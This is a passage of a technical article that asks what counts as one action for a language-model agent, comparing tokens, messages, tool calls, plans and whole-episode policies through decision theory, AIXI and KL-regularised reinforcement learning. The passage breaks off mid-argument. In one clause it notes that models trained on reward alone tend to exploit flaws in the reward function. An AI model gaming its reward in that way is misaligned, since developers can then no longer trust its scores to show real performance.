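# What counts as one action of a language-model agent: tokens, messages, tool calls, plans and policies

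## Formal agents and how a language model produces text

A language-model agent is a program that carries out tasks, such as repairing software or searching for documents, by repeatedly running a large language model. A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and continues it. Researchers who want to predict how these agents will behave often borrow from decision theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. Both fields describe an agent as picking one action at a time from a set of available actions.

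A chess program's actions are plainly its moves, but it is less obvious what counts as an action for a language-model agent. The same hour of work is a long string of word fragments, a shorter series of messages, and a few dozen commands to other software. An observer can treat each fragment, message or command as one choice. The unit of action is the stretch of output that a description treats as one choice. Claims that a model optimises something, is short-sighted or plans are about its choices, so each presupposes a unit of action.

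### The formal agent

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, gives the usual definition. An agent and an environment interact at time steps t = 0, 1, 2, .... At each step the agent receives a state Sₜ and picks an action Aₜ from the set available in that state. One step later it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁, which is a single number, and the next state Sₜ₊₁. One such round is a decision step. A function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability that state s′ and reward r follow when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future, so that earlier history adds nothing to the prediction.

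One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The state is its battery charge, high or low. At high charge, the robot can search for cans for a certain period or wait for someone to bring one. At low charge, it can also return to its charger. Each can gives a reward of 1, and the reward is −3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot. "Search" is a single action here, although the robot makes many movements during it. The decision process leaves out the parts of the control system that handle navigation.

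A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each possible action. The return is the total reward from a given step onwards. In tasks with a natural end, such as games, it is a plain sum up to the last step, and one complete run from start to end is an episode. Where the interaction has no end the sum can grow without limit, and the usual remedy is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

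Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, delaying a reward of 1 by ten steps reduces its weight to about 0.35. The exponent is the number of decision steps, not seconds. The horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards are included in the sum, so an agent with a horizon of one considers only the next reward.

Two value functions measure how good a policy is. V^π(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows π. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows π after that. For the best possible policy, marked with a star, the two fit together as follows:

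V∗(s) = max over a of Q∗(s, a)

Q∗(s, a) = sum over s′ and r of p(s′, r | s, a) · [r + γV∗(s′)]

An agent that has Q∗ can act well without looking ahead, because Q∗ already accounts for the later consequences of each action. It takes the action with the highest Q∗ in the current state.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a more general and much more idealised agent. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes its interaction with the environment in cycles. In cycle k, the agent outputs an action, which its policy determines from the history of all earlier actions and perceptions. The environment then returns a perception, made up of an observation and a reward, with a probability that depends on that history and the new action. This repeats for a fixed lifetime of m cycles. The complete history serves as the state, so no state ever occurs twice.

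The action rule is easiest to follow in two stages. Suppose first that the agent knows μ, the true probabilities of the environment's responses. Write h for the history so far, aₖ for the action in cycle k, and xₖ for the perception, which includes the reward rₖ. Then

V(h) = max over aₖ of the sum over xₖ of [rₖ + V(h, aₖ, xₖ)] · μ(xₖ | h, aₖ)

with V equal to zero once the last cycle is over. Working backwards from cycle m gives the best action now. The second stage removes the assumption that the agent knows μ. AIXI replaces μ by a mixture over all computer programs that could be the environment and that reproduce the history so far, where a program of ℓ bits has weight 2^−ℓ, so that short programs count for more. No computer can carry out this calculation in full. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accordingly describes AIXI as a theory or formal definition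 more than an algorithm.

Hutter illustrates the horizon with a series of chess games in which each cycle is one move and the agent receives a reward of 1 only when it wins. An agent whose horizon is much longer than a typical game performs as well as one that counts all future reward. An agent with a horizon of one cycle would play terribly, even with a finer reward based on the number of pieces on the board.

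Expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, needs less machinery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* starts from acts, which are in some sense things the decision-maker can do; from states of the world, which lie outside her control; and from outcomes. It assumes that these divide up the possibilities in such a way that the agent performs exactly one act and exactly one outcome follows. The expected utility of an act A is then

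EU(A) = sum over outcomes o of P_A(o) · U(o)

where P_A(o) is the probability of the outcome on the supposition that the agent performs A, and U(o) is its utility, a number for how good it is. The rule is to choose an act with the highest total. Take someone who is about to go for a walk with a 0.6 chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home has utility 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. The totals are 5 and 4, so the umbrella wins. The calculation would never turn up a third option, such as postponing the walk, unless somebody had put it on the list. Coherence theorems, which derive the rule from conditions on an agent's preferences, also take the options as given.

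### The language model

A language model works on tokens. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually somewhere between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand. From a sequence of tokens the network computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. These next-token probabilities determine the probability of any longer text through the chain rule:

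P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If the model gives "is" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France", and then gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8, the chain rule gives the two-word continuation a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The chain rule holds for every probability distribution over sequences, so being able to factorise a model's output this way doesn't tell us how the network computes each probability.

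To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to the network's probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the network again on the longer sequence. This loop is called autoregressive generation. A setting called temperature adjusts how even the probabilities are before the draw, and at temperature zero the program takes the most probable token each time. The loop stops when the program draws an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. A message is everything the model writes between two inputs from outside.

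Developers train such a network in at least two phases. The first, pretraining, uses a very large body of existing text. At each position the network receives the tokens that came before in the text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is −log P of the token that actually follows, and training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss. Even if the model gave the right token a tiny probability, the next prediction still starts from the original text. This is called teacher forcing, and it means that nothing the model outputs during pretraining changes its later input. Hutter calls an environment passive when the agent's output has no influence on the sequence to come. In his treatment of sequence prediction with known probabilities, an agent that maximises all future reward makes the same predictions as one that maximises only the next reward.

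In the second phase, reinforcement learning, the model generates whole messages, or whole runs with many messages. Each output then gets a score, which may come from a second network that predicts human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. An update raises the probability of the tokens in outputs that scored above average and lowers it for outputs that scored below. In the simplest version, the update is the score, relative to that average, times the gradient of log P(message). The log-probability of a message is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a single score affects every token in it. Training no longer uses teacher forcing, so each token the model samples becomes part of the input for the next.

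A language model only outputs tokens, and the software around it, called the harness, uses them to do things like open a file or send an email. Suppose a user asks a coding agent why a test fails. The harness puts the request into the model's input along with a description of the available tools. The model outputs a sentence or two and then a tool call, which is a short passage in an agreed format that gives the name of a tool and its arguments. The harness parses the call, runs the tests, appends the results to the text and starts the model again. If the call lacks a bracket, the harness may return an error message and run nothing. The episode ends when the model produces a message with no tool call in it, or when the harness reaches a limit on time or length. Whether a string of tokens deletes a file therefore depends on the harness as well as on the model, because one harness may run the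 string as a command while another treats it as plain text.

### What the theories leave open

Each of these formal theories is a rule for choosing from a given set of actions, and those that cover sequences of choices also take the length of a step as given. Identifying the actions and steps in a real system is a separate task.

The formalism in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* leaves the choice of time steps and actions open. Time steps need not be fixed intervals of real time. Actions can be the voltages on a robot's motors, decisions such as whether to go to graduate school, or purely mental acts such as directing attention. Sutton and Barto call the choice of states and actions "at present more art than science". In one of their exercises, a driver's actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the steering wheel and pedals, the torque on the tyres, or choices of destination. The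 reader has to say which level is right, and whether there is a fundamental reason to prefer it or the choice is free. Sutton and Barto's lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning*, cover the same material under the heading "Getting the Degree of Abstraction Right". *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that physical systems keep running without waiting for a decision, so anyone controlling one digitally has to choose how long each time step should be.

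In the 2003 text, Hutter counts the size of the input and output spaces among the "minor parameters" of his model and assumes that both spaces are finite. One cycle covers one move in chess, or one predicted bit in sequence prediction. He states that AIXI does depend on the choice of the two spaces, but adds that "we do not expect any bias" when they are sufficiently simple, for instance all strings of length 2^16. He regards only the dependence on the horizon as non-trivial. He also holds that large enough spaces serve every need in principle, though the agent then has more to learn. For example, an agent that plays tic-tac-toe through a camera and a monitor also has to learn vision and drawing. In a remark on game theory, he treats the agent's entire behaviour as one action, so that AIXI becomes the single action with the highest expected reward.

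Six years later, Hutter held the same position with a more explicit caveat. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), he lists the action and observation spaces, the horizon and the choice of universal computer as parameters of AIXI. He writes that, strictly speaking, AIXI is unique only if it is essentially independent of them, and adds, "I expect this to be true, but it has not been proven yet." He also says that spaces with just two elements are enough if complex actions and observations are broken into sequences. Majeed and Hutter later did this for actions in *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They split every action into a fixed number of smaller ones and let the environment react only after the last of these. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which adapts that work, gives exact equivalence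 proofs and notes that the split requires a longer planning horizon. These proofs relate two descriptions of one given problem, so they do not establish that AIXI is essentially independent of its parameters.

In a language-model agent, a decision step could end with each token, each message, each result the harness returns, or only when the episode is over. Any of these can satisfy the definition of a Markov decision process if the state includes enough of the history and the reward is specified. That definition doesn't determine which one to use, and neither does AIXI's cycle or the formula for expected utility.

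## Five ways to divide a model's behaviour into actions

Suppose a user asks an agent to free some space on her nearly full disk. The agent writes a few sentences of reasoning and then calls a tool that lists the largest files. The harness returns the list, which includes a 30-gigabyte backup from 2021 and a newer backup. After more reasoning, the agent calls a tool that deletes the 2021 backup. The harness confirms the deletion, and the agent tells the user what it removed.

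Suppose the first message has 40 tokens of reasoning and a 20-token tool call, the second has 60 tokens of reasoning and a 20-token tool call, and the report has 40 tokens. The model outputs 180 tokens in all. The table describes this episode in five ways.

| Unit | Action set | State | Between two steps | Steps in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The vocabulary, for instance 100,000 tokens | All the text so far | The program appends the token; after the last token of a message, the harness also runs any tool call and appends the result | 180 |
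| Message | Every string of tokens up to the length limit | All the text before the message | The harness parses the message, runs the tool and appends the result | 3 |
| Tool call | Every command the harness can execute, with its arguments | The request, the earlier calls and their results | The tool runs, and the model writes text up to the next call | 2, or 3 with the report |
| Plan | Every course of behaviour with a condition for ending it | Everything that happened before the plan began | The agent carries out the plan, often through several calls | 2 (clear space, then report) |
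| Episode policy | Every complete rule for the episode | The situation before the first prompt | Nothing, because there is only one step | 1 |

The first row is the token-level decision process. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) describes it for mathematics and coding problems. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the model receives a reward of 1 at the end if a program can find and verify a correct solution in the text. Nearly all transitions are deterministic. In the example, 177 of the 180 tokens only lengthen the text, and the other three each end a message, after which the harness or the user acts. A few of the 177, such as those that name the file, affect the outcome far more than the rest.

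If each message counts as one action, the set of possible actions is enormous. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per message allow more than 10^5000 different messages. *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses this unit to train a model on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. Each action is a full response, which contains both reasoning and an executable move. If the task ends after a single message, as when a user asks one question and gets one answer, it can be described as a message-level bandit, in which the model takes one action and receives one reward.

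The tool-call description drops the reasoning from the state. The agent still has a well-defined policy as long as the tools respond only to the calls. The probability of the next call is then an average over all the reasoning the model might have written, given the earlier calls and results. Whether the agent's report counts as a third action is a matter of convention. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) treats answering as an action, giving a question-answering agent three commands: search Wikipedia, look up a string on a page, and finish with an answer.

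The number of plans depends on how finely one divides the work. "Clear space" covers both tool calls and ends when enough disk space is free. Splitting it into "find a large file" and "delete it" would give two plans with one call each, so dividing by plan would give the same actions as dividing by tool call.

An episode policy also covers what the agent would have done in situations that did not arise, such as if the list had contained only holiday photos. Suppose there are ten possible commands and the first one can have five possible results. There are 100 fixed sequences of two commands. But a policy specifies a first command and a second command for each of the five results, so there are 10 × 10⁵, or a million, policies. The model does not choose among them while running, because its training, the prompt and the harness settle the policy before the episode starts. Hutter uses this unit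 when he remarks that in game theory an agent's entire behaviour is one action.

### From text to commands

The parser is the part of the harness that extracts a command from a message. Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Mobile Agent*, define it for an agent that operates a phone by tapping and dragging on the screen. Their parser is a deterministic function ξ from V*, the set of all finite token sequences, to A, the set of commands. It discards reasoning and formatting, so when the model outputs the text y, the phone receives only the command a = ξ(y).

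It is also many-to-one. In the disk example, the model could have reasoned in other words or put the arguments of the call in a different order, and the harness would still have deleted the same file. The probability of a command is therefore a sum over texts:

P(a | h) = sum over all y with ξ(y) = a of P(y | h)

where h is the history so far. This can change which action is the most probable. Suppose that one message, with probability 0.4, deletes a log file, and that four differently worded messages, each with probability 0.15, delete the backup. The most probable message deletes the log file. The most probable tool call deletes the backup, with probability 0.6.

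Training can use both units. In Beechey and colleagues' set-up, the phone responds only to complete commands, but the training algorithm estimates how much each token improved the expected return. For a token in the middle of a message, the estimate starts from the difference in value between the text with the token and the text without it. The reward that follows the command enters the calculation only at the last token.

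A parser determines what a text does in one situation. Comparing an agent's choices across situations is harder, because the same text can be a different action in another situation. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) study what an agent would have done in different circumstances, given what it did in the actual ones.

Earlier methods answered "what if" questions token by token. One way to sample a token is to add a random number, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the network's score for each token in the vocabulary and then take the token with the highest total. The investigator infers which random numbers could have led to the observed token, changes the prompt or the network, and runs the sampler again with those numbers. The observed token must have had a fairly high random number, so the method always raises that token's probability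 in the new situation.

Pona and colleagues show how the token-level method can fail in a text game with numbered options. An agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the altered scene, a lion approaches, and option 2 is to face it. The token-level method raises the probability of "2", so the agent's caution with the bear makes it more likely to face the lion. They propose adding a variable Y for what an action means in its situation, here whether it is cautious or courageous. Their method infers the random factors behind the observed Y, predicts Y in the new scene, and then reweights the available actions by how well they fit that prediction. Suppose the agent would ordinarily face the lion with probability 0.5 and take the two cautious options with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. If the predicted Y is certain to be "cautious", the three probabilities become 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

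The researchers compared the two methods on two writing tasks. In the first, GPT-2-XL completed 250 short biographies. The researchers then altered the model's internal representations so that it wrote as if about women instead of men, and used each method to work out how it would have completed the same biographies. According to a classifier, the most probable profession changed in 40% of cases under the token-level method and 4% under the new one. In one example, the token-level method turned a journalist into a lawyer. In the second task, the prompts came from Reddit comments, and the researchers replaced the last token of each. The main emotion of the continuation changed in 32% of cases under the token-level method and 2% under the new one for GPT-2-XL, and in 37% and 5% for Llama-3.2-1B. When another language model drew up the categories, the new method still changed fewer continuations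 than the token-level method, but it preserved less than before. On the Reddit task, the rates were 54% for the token-level method and 27% for the new one with GPT-2-XL, and 67% and 41% with Llama-3.2-1B.

The new method's low rates are partly built in, because it conditions on the same category that the test then measures. Nobody can observe what a model would have written, so neither method's answers can be checked against fact. The token-level rates are more informative, because they show that the profession or emotion still changes in about a third of cases or more when the random numbers are kept fixed. A third experiment used text games with moral annotations, but produced only illustrative scenes. It also exposed a problem with the comparison, since a new scene may offer more options than the old one. The extra option then has no inferred random number, so Pona and colleagues had to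 fill in a zero.

The token-level method shows what this sampler would have output with the same random numbers, which is rarely what someone wants to know about an agent's conduct. But the alternative requires the investigator to choose Y, and Pona and colleagues warn that the categories can be too coarse or too fine.

### Reasoning text

More than half of the tokens in the disk example are reasoning, which the parser discards. One convention counts each stretch of reasoning as an internal action, which changes only the agent's context. Another counts it as part of choosing the next tool call, much as a chess player's thinking is part of choosing a move.

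The internal-action convention for these agents goes back to Yao and colleagues. They enlarge the agent's action set from A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all texts. An action from L, called a thought, doesn't change the environment or yield an observation, but it becomes part of the context for later steps. In their experiments with the model PaLM-540B, removing the thoughts lowered accuracy from 60.9% to 58.9% on a fact-checking test and from 27.4% to 25.7% on a test of questions that require several facts. These results are consistent with both conventions.

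In ReAct's own prompts, a thought takes up a full round of the loop. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a "think" action gets the reply "OK". Some later prompts keep the vocabulary without the separate round. For ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, a prompt in *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (2026) offers the model two actions, "THOUGHT" and "ACTION". A model that picks "THOUGHT" has to write its thoughts and then output an action in the same turn.

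*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) counts retrieval, learning and reasoning as internal actions. Retrieval reads from long-term memory, learning writes to it, and reasoning updates short-term working memory. The agent also uses reasoning and retrieval in a decision cycle, to propose and evaluate candidate actions before it executes an external action or a learning action. The agent's reasoning about the two backups is therefore both an action and a stage in choosing the deletion.

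Hanna and Corrado model thinking as an action by adding a set of thought states and a set of thought actions to an ordinary Markov decision process. A thought action earns no reward and leaves the environment's state s unchanged, but it moves the agent from one thought state τ to another, and the policy may behave differently in each. In this model, an optimal policy never takes a thought action. If it took k thought actions in state s and then acted from thought state τ′, its value would be γᵏ times the value of acting from τ′ straight away, where γ is the discount factor. Taking the same external action at once would therefore be better. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative and that a positive reward is always reachable. It also relies on discounting, because at γ = 1 the delay would not lower the value.

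Thinking helps an agent only while its policy is imperfect. In each state, a step of policy improvement selects the action with the highest Q-value under the current policy. Hanna and Corrado prove that if such a step replaces an external action with a thought action, the current policy must have a higher value in the new thought state than in the old one. In their toy example, an agent in a row of ten squares initially walks away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, it switches thought state first and then walks to the goal. After ten rounds, it walks straight to the goal from every square without thinking.

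Thoughts and external actions both consist of tokens in a language model. Hanna and Corrado classify tokens as external actions if they affect how a program evaluates the response, and as thoughts if the parser discards them. The same word can therefore be either, depending on the parser. To test whether thoughts help, Hanna and Corrado had eleven models add five four-digit numbers. Accuracy rose for every model when the prompt included the partial sums, in one case from 5% to 96%. Because the researchers wrote the partial sums themselves, the result shows that such text makes a correct answer more likely, but not that a model would choose to write it.

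*ReflAct* (2025) reports how far a thought narrows down the next action, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 134 ALFWorld tasks. The measure is entropy, which is zero when one action is certain and grows as the probabilities even out. Mean entropy was 1.23 without a thought and 0.30 after one. If the logarithms are natural, that is like going from about 3.4 equally likely actions to about 1.35. This fall can't decide between the conventions. It favours the second in that much of the choosing seems to take place in the thought, but listing the files also narrows down what to delete, and listing files is plainly an action. The fall also doesn't mean that the agent is more predictable overall, since the model might write a different thought on another run.

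Both conventions fit the formal definitions. The disk example has five steps if thoughts are counted separately (two thoughts, two tool calls and the report) and three if they are counted as part of the calls. Reasoning is internal only if nothing outside the model responds to it. In *ReSpAct* (2024), the user can read the agent's thoughts but can't influence them, whereas a remark addressed to the user is a "dialogue action" that may get a reply. If a monitoring program halts the run whenever the reasoning mentions deleting a backup, the reasoning affects the environment and no longer meets Yao and colleagues' definition of a thought.

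### Plans as options

Reinforcement learning has a formal version of a plan, the option, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999. An option has a set of states in which it can start, an inner policy that picks actions while it runs, and a stopping rule that gives the probability of ending in each state. The option "clear space" might start in any state where the disk is more than 90% full. Its inner policy lists the largest files, deletes one that nobody needs, and repeats. It stops when 20 gigabytes are free or nothing suitable is left to delete.

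A single tool call is an option that always stops after one step. Longer options can take different numbers of steps, so the agent's choices between options form a semi-Markov decision process, in which the time between choices can vary. An agent may also stop an option before its stopping rule applies. This never lowers the expected return if the agent stops early only when choosing again has a higher value than continuing.

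For most language-model agents, an observer has to infer where one plan ends and the next begins. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent mark this explicitly by outputting three fields in a fixed order at every turn. The first is either KEEP or SWITCH. The second is the current subgoal, which the model copies from the previous turn after KEEP and writes anew after SWITCH. The third is the action. The keep-or-switch decision serves as the stopping rule, and the way the model picks actions under a given subgoal is the inner policy. The model may write any subgoal in any state, so there is no separate condition for where a subgoal can start. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method reached 97.4% success on ALFWorld and 83.3% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, 6.6 and 8.3 points above the best earlier method.

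Training gives each field its own credit. For the keep-or-switch decision, the algorithm estimates the return from choosing a new subgoal and subtracts the estimated return from continuing with the old one. It multiplies this difference by 1 − β if the model switched and by −β if it kept the old subgoal, where β is the probability the model assigned to switching. For example, if the estimated return is 0.7 for a new subgoal and 0.5 for the old one, and β is 0.25, switching receives a credit of 0.15 and keeping receives −0.05.

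This doesn't guarantee that the subgoals last. Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, trained the small model Qwen3-0.6B with HiPER on ALFWorld and found that subgoals lasted 1.7 turns on average. On 55% of turns, the agent replaced a subgoal that was only one turn old. The researchers point out that if every subgoal ends after one turn, the actions have the same distribution as those of a policy with no subgoals, and the plan level adds nothing.

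Their remedy subtracts 0.1 from the credit for switching when the subgoal is one turn old, and 0.1 from the credit for keeping when it is eight or more turns old. The average subgoal then lasted 4.0 turns, and early switches fell to 7% of turns. Success on ALFWorld rose from 83.3% to 91.4%, but each method had three training runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from almost zero to 16 points. Raising the penalty to 0.4 reduced early switches to 2%, but success fell to 87.5%.

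The number of plans in an episode thus depended on a small penalty during training, even though the tasks and the network were the same. In one of the HiPER runs, only 1.6% of the outputs still had a valid structure at the end of training, so the software could hardly ever read a keep-or-switch decision. That agent still solved 81% of its validation tasks. Written subgoals make plans easy to count, but an agent can evidently do well even when that count has become meaningless.

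### Hard cases

Even at the token level, the same text can count as different numbers of actions. A vocabulary often contains a word as well as its parts, so the model can produce the string "backup" as one token or as "back" followed by "up". The first is one action and the second is two, but the parser reads the same string. If the single token has probability 0.30, and "back" has probability 0.02 with "up" following half the time, the string has a total probability of 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.31. The difference can also affect later steps, because some harnesses store the text and convert it into tokens again for the next round. The model may then receive a different token sequence from the one it produced.

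Speculative decoding changes how tokens are computed without changing their probabilities. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. Let q be the small model's probability for a drafted token and p the large model's. The program accepts the token with probability p/q, or with certainty if p is larger than q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p exceeds q, in proportion to the excess, and discards the rest of the draft. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the large model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 while the small model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The program drafts the first token 80% of the time and accepts it in three quarters of those cases, so it outputs that token with probability 0.6. It outputs the second token with probability 0.4, of which 0.2 comes from accepted drafts and 0.2 from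 replacing the first token after a rejection, so both probabilities match the large model's.

The token-level policy is therefore the same with or without the small model, but the small model reduces the number of passes through the large network. If each pass yields three tokens on average, the 180 tokens of the disk example take 60 passes. Using the small model can also change the answers to token-level "what if" questions, because those answers depend on the random numbers and on the rule that turns them into tokens. So two systems can assign the same probability to every possible text and still differ in what they would have written under other circumstances.

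Diffusion language models fit the token-level description less well. They typically start with a row of blanks and fill in several positions per round, not necessarily from left to right. In the call that deletes the backup, the file name might appear in the second round and the word "delete" in the fifth, so there is no "text so far" for a next token to extend. It is more natural to treat the partly filled message as the state, and a set of positions with the tokens to put there as the action. The chain rule still defines a probability for each token given the tokens to its left, but the model doesn't sample from those probabilities to generate the text. The message and tool-call descriptions still apply unchanged, because the parser works on the finished message.

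A single message can also contain several tool calls. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* allows for this, since one run of the model may result in one or more actions. If the agent's second message had contained two calls, each deleting one file, it would be one action at the message level and two at the tool-call level, but the model would have written the second call before it could see the result of the first. In the formal model, an observation follows every action, so the two calls together make up one decision step. They can also be treated as two steps with an empty observation in between, a device Majeed and Hutter use to split large actions. Conversely, a single call can run a script that deletes a hundred files. This is one action at the tool-call level, and the agent has no opportunity to stop after the first file.

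## When changing the unit changes the best behaviour

An agent's best output can depend on the unit an observer uses to describe it, even though its actual output does not. Choosing the best token at each position, the best message at each turn or the best policy for the episode can produce three different outputs. Within a single message, these outputs are the same if a few conditions hold. Language-model agents often break these conditions because tools return results halfway through a task, programs pick tokens one at a time without looking ahead, and harnesses cut or summarise long contexts.

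### Why tokens and messages can agree

Suppose a model answers a prompt x with a single message y and receives a reward r(x, y) once the message is complete. In the message-level bandit, the best action is the message with the highest reward. In the token-level decision process, the best first token is the one that begins this message. For messages of two tokens,

max over y₁ and y₂ of r(x, y₁y₂) = max over y₁ of [max over y₂ of r(x, y₁y₂)]

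The expression in brackets is V∗, the value of the text after its first token. Between the two tokens, the program only appends the first one. Waiting to choose the second token therefore gives the model no new information about the world, so it can do just as well by choosing both at once.

The agreement also covers the objective that developers commonly use in reinforcement learning. A model that maximises reward alone tends to exploit flaws in the reward function, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, which is usually the model as it was before this phase of training. The objective is

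J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

where both averages are over the messages that π produces. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It is zero when the two models give every message the same probability and grows as they move apart. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty.

At the message level, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each message by a factor that grows with its reward:

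π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all messages, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the equation for r and substituting the result into J gives J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π∗). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is negative unless π equals π∗, when it is zero, so π∗ is optimal.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive the same policy token by token. They use a soft value function, which replaces the maximum in the ordinary value function by a weighted sum. In a slightly rearranged form, the soft value of a complete message is its reward, and the soft value of an unfinished text s is

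V(s) = β log [sum over tokens a of π_ref(a|s) · exp(V(s + a)/β)]

where s + a is the text with a appended. As β approaches zero, V(s) approaches the reward of the best message that can still follow from s. The best next-token probabilities are

π∗(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp[(V(s + a) − V(s))/β]

By the chain rule, the probability of the whole message is the product of these probabilities. Each intermediate soft value appears in the exponent once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel and the product is π_ref(y|x) · exp[(r(x, y) − V(x))/β]. Since exp(V(x)/β) equals Z(x), this is the same as the message-level formula.

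In a simple example, the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and every message is exactly two tokens long. The reference model gives each of the four messages a probability of 1/4. The factor exp(r/β) is 1 for AA, AB and BA, and 5 for BB. The message-level formula therefore gives the first three messages a probability of 1/8 each and BB 5/8. The first token is B with probability 6/8, even though a B in first position adds no reward by itself.

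The token-level calculation works backwards from the last token. After A, the average of the two factors is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and after B it is (1 + 5)/2 = 3. At the start it is (1 + 3)/2 = 2. The probability of B as the first token is 1/2 · 3/2 = 3/4, and the probability of a second B after it is 1/2 · 5/3 = 5/6. The probability of BB is therefore 5/8, as before. A policy that maximised only the immediate reward of each token would pick the first token at random and produce BB with probability 5/12, or about 0.42. Its J would be 0.55β, compared with 0.69β for the best policy.

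The penalty can also be written either as a sum over tokens or as a single term for the whole text, and Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) do both in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. In the example, the first token contributes about 0.13 to the KL divergence and the second about 0.18, which add up to the divergence of 0.31 between the two distributions over whole messages.

How the reward is spread over the tokens also doesn't matter, as long as the total stays the same. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual practice, in which the last token receives the score of the whole message and the earlier tokens receive only their share of the penalty. A designer could also add 1 to the reward for a B in first position and subtract 1 from the reward of the token that follows it, without changing the ranking of policies. A discount factor for each token would break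 this equivalence, because a long message would then be worth less than a short one with the same score.

The basic policy gradient, the update rule for a policy that earns a reward of r, is the same at both levels as well:

∇E[r(x, y)] = E[r(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x)] = E[r(x, y) · sum over t of ∇log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

The two right-hand sides are equal because a message's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The token-level method multiplies each token's gradient by the total reward from that token onwards. If the only reward comes at the end and is not discounted, that total is r(x, y) for every token, so both methods compute the same update from the same sample.

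If some rewards come earlier, the token-level method ignores, for each token, the rewards that came before it. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) goes through the proof that this doesn't change the gradient estimate on average. The next-token probabilities always add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero, and the omitted terms would add only noise. Training algorithms that also estimate a value for each token can still behave differently in practice.

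Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*. They construct an exact two-way conversion between next-token models and energy-based models, which give each complete text a score and make its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. To convert from whole texts to tokens, one takes each token's immediate reward and adds the soft value of the text that token leads to. The conversion assumes unrestricted functions, as if the model were a table with an entry for every possible text.

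A real network has to approximate that table. Computing the soft values exactly takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length of the text. Blondel and colleagues also show that the KL divergence between the exact and approximate models is at most 2T times the largest error in any next-token score, where T is the maximum length in tokens. For 1,000 tokens and errors of up to 0.001, the bound is 2, which still allows the two models' probabilities for a typical text to differ by a factor of about seven.

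In experiments with models small enough to compute the sums exactly, both kinds of model reached the same minimum loss. This agrees with the algebra, but it does not show how well a large network can estimate the soft value of an unfinished text. Blondel and colleagues name this as a limitation, since a next-token model has to evaluate the current token and account for all possible continuations at the same time.

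### Information that arrives during a plan

The argument for a single message relied on the agent receiving no new information between tokens, but an agent usually does receive some between tool calls. Suppose the agent in the disk example first checks whether the newer backup is readable and then deletes something. Deleting the 2021 backup has a value of 1 if the newer one is readable and −10 if it isn't. Deleting some old downloads has a value of 0.6 either way. The newer backup is readable with probability 0.8.

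If the agent has to choose both calls in advance, deleting the 2021 backup has an expected value of 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · (−10) = −1.2. The best fixed sequence therefore deletes the downloads, which has an expected value of 0.6. If the agent can read the result of the check first, it deletes the 2021 backup when the newer one is readable and the downloads otherwise. The expected value is then 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.92.

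In general, choosing after an observation o is at least as good as choosing before it:

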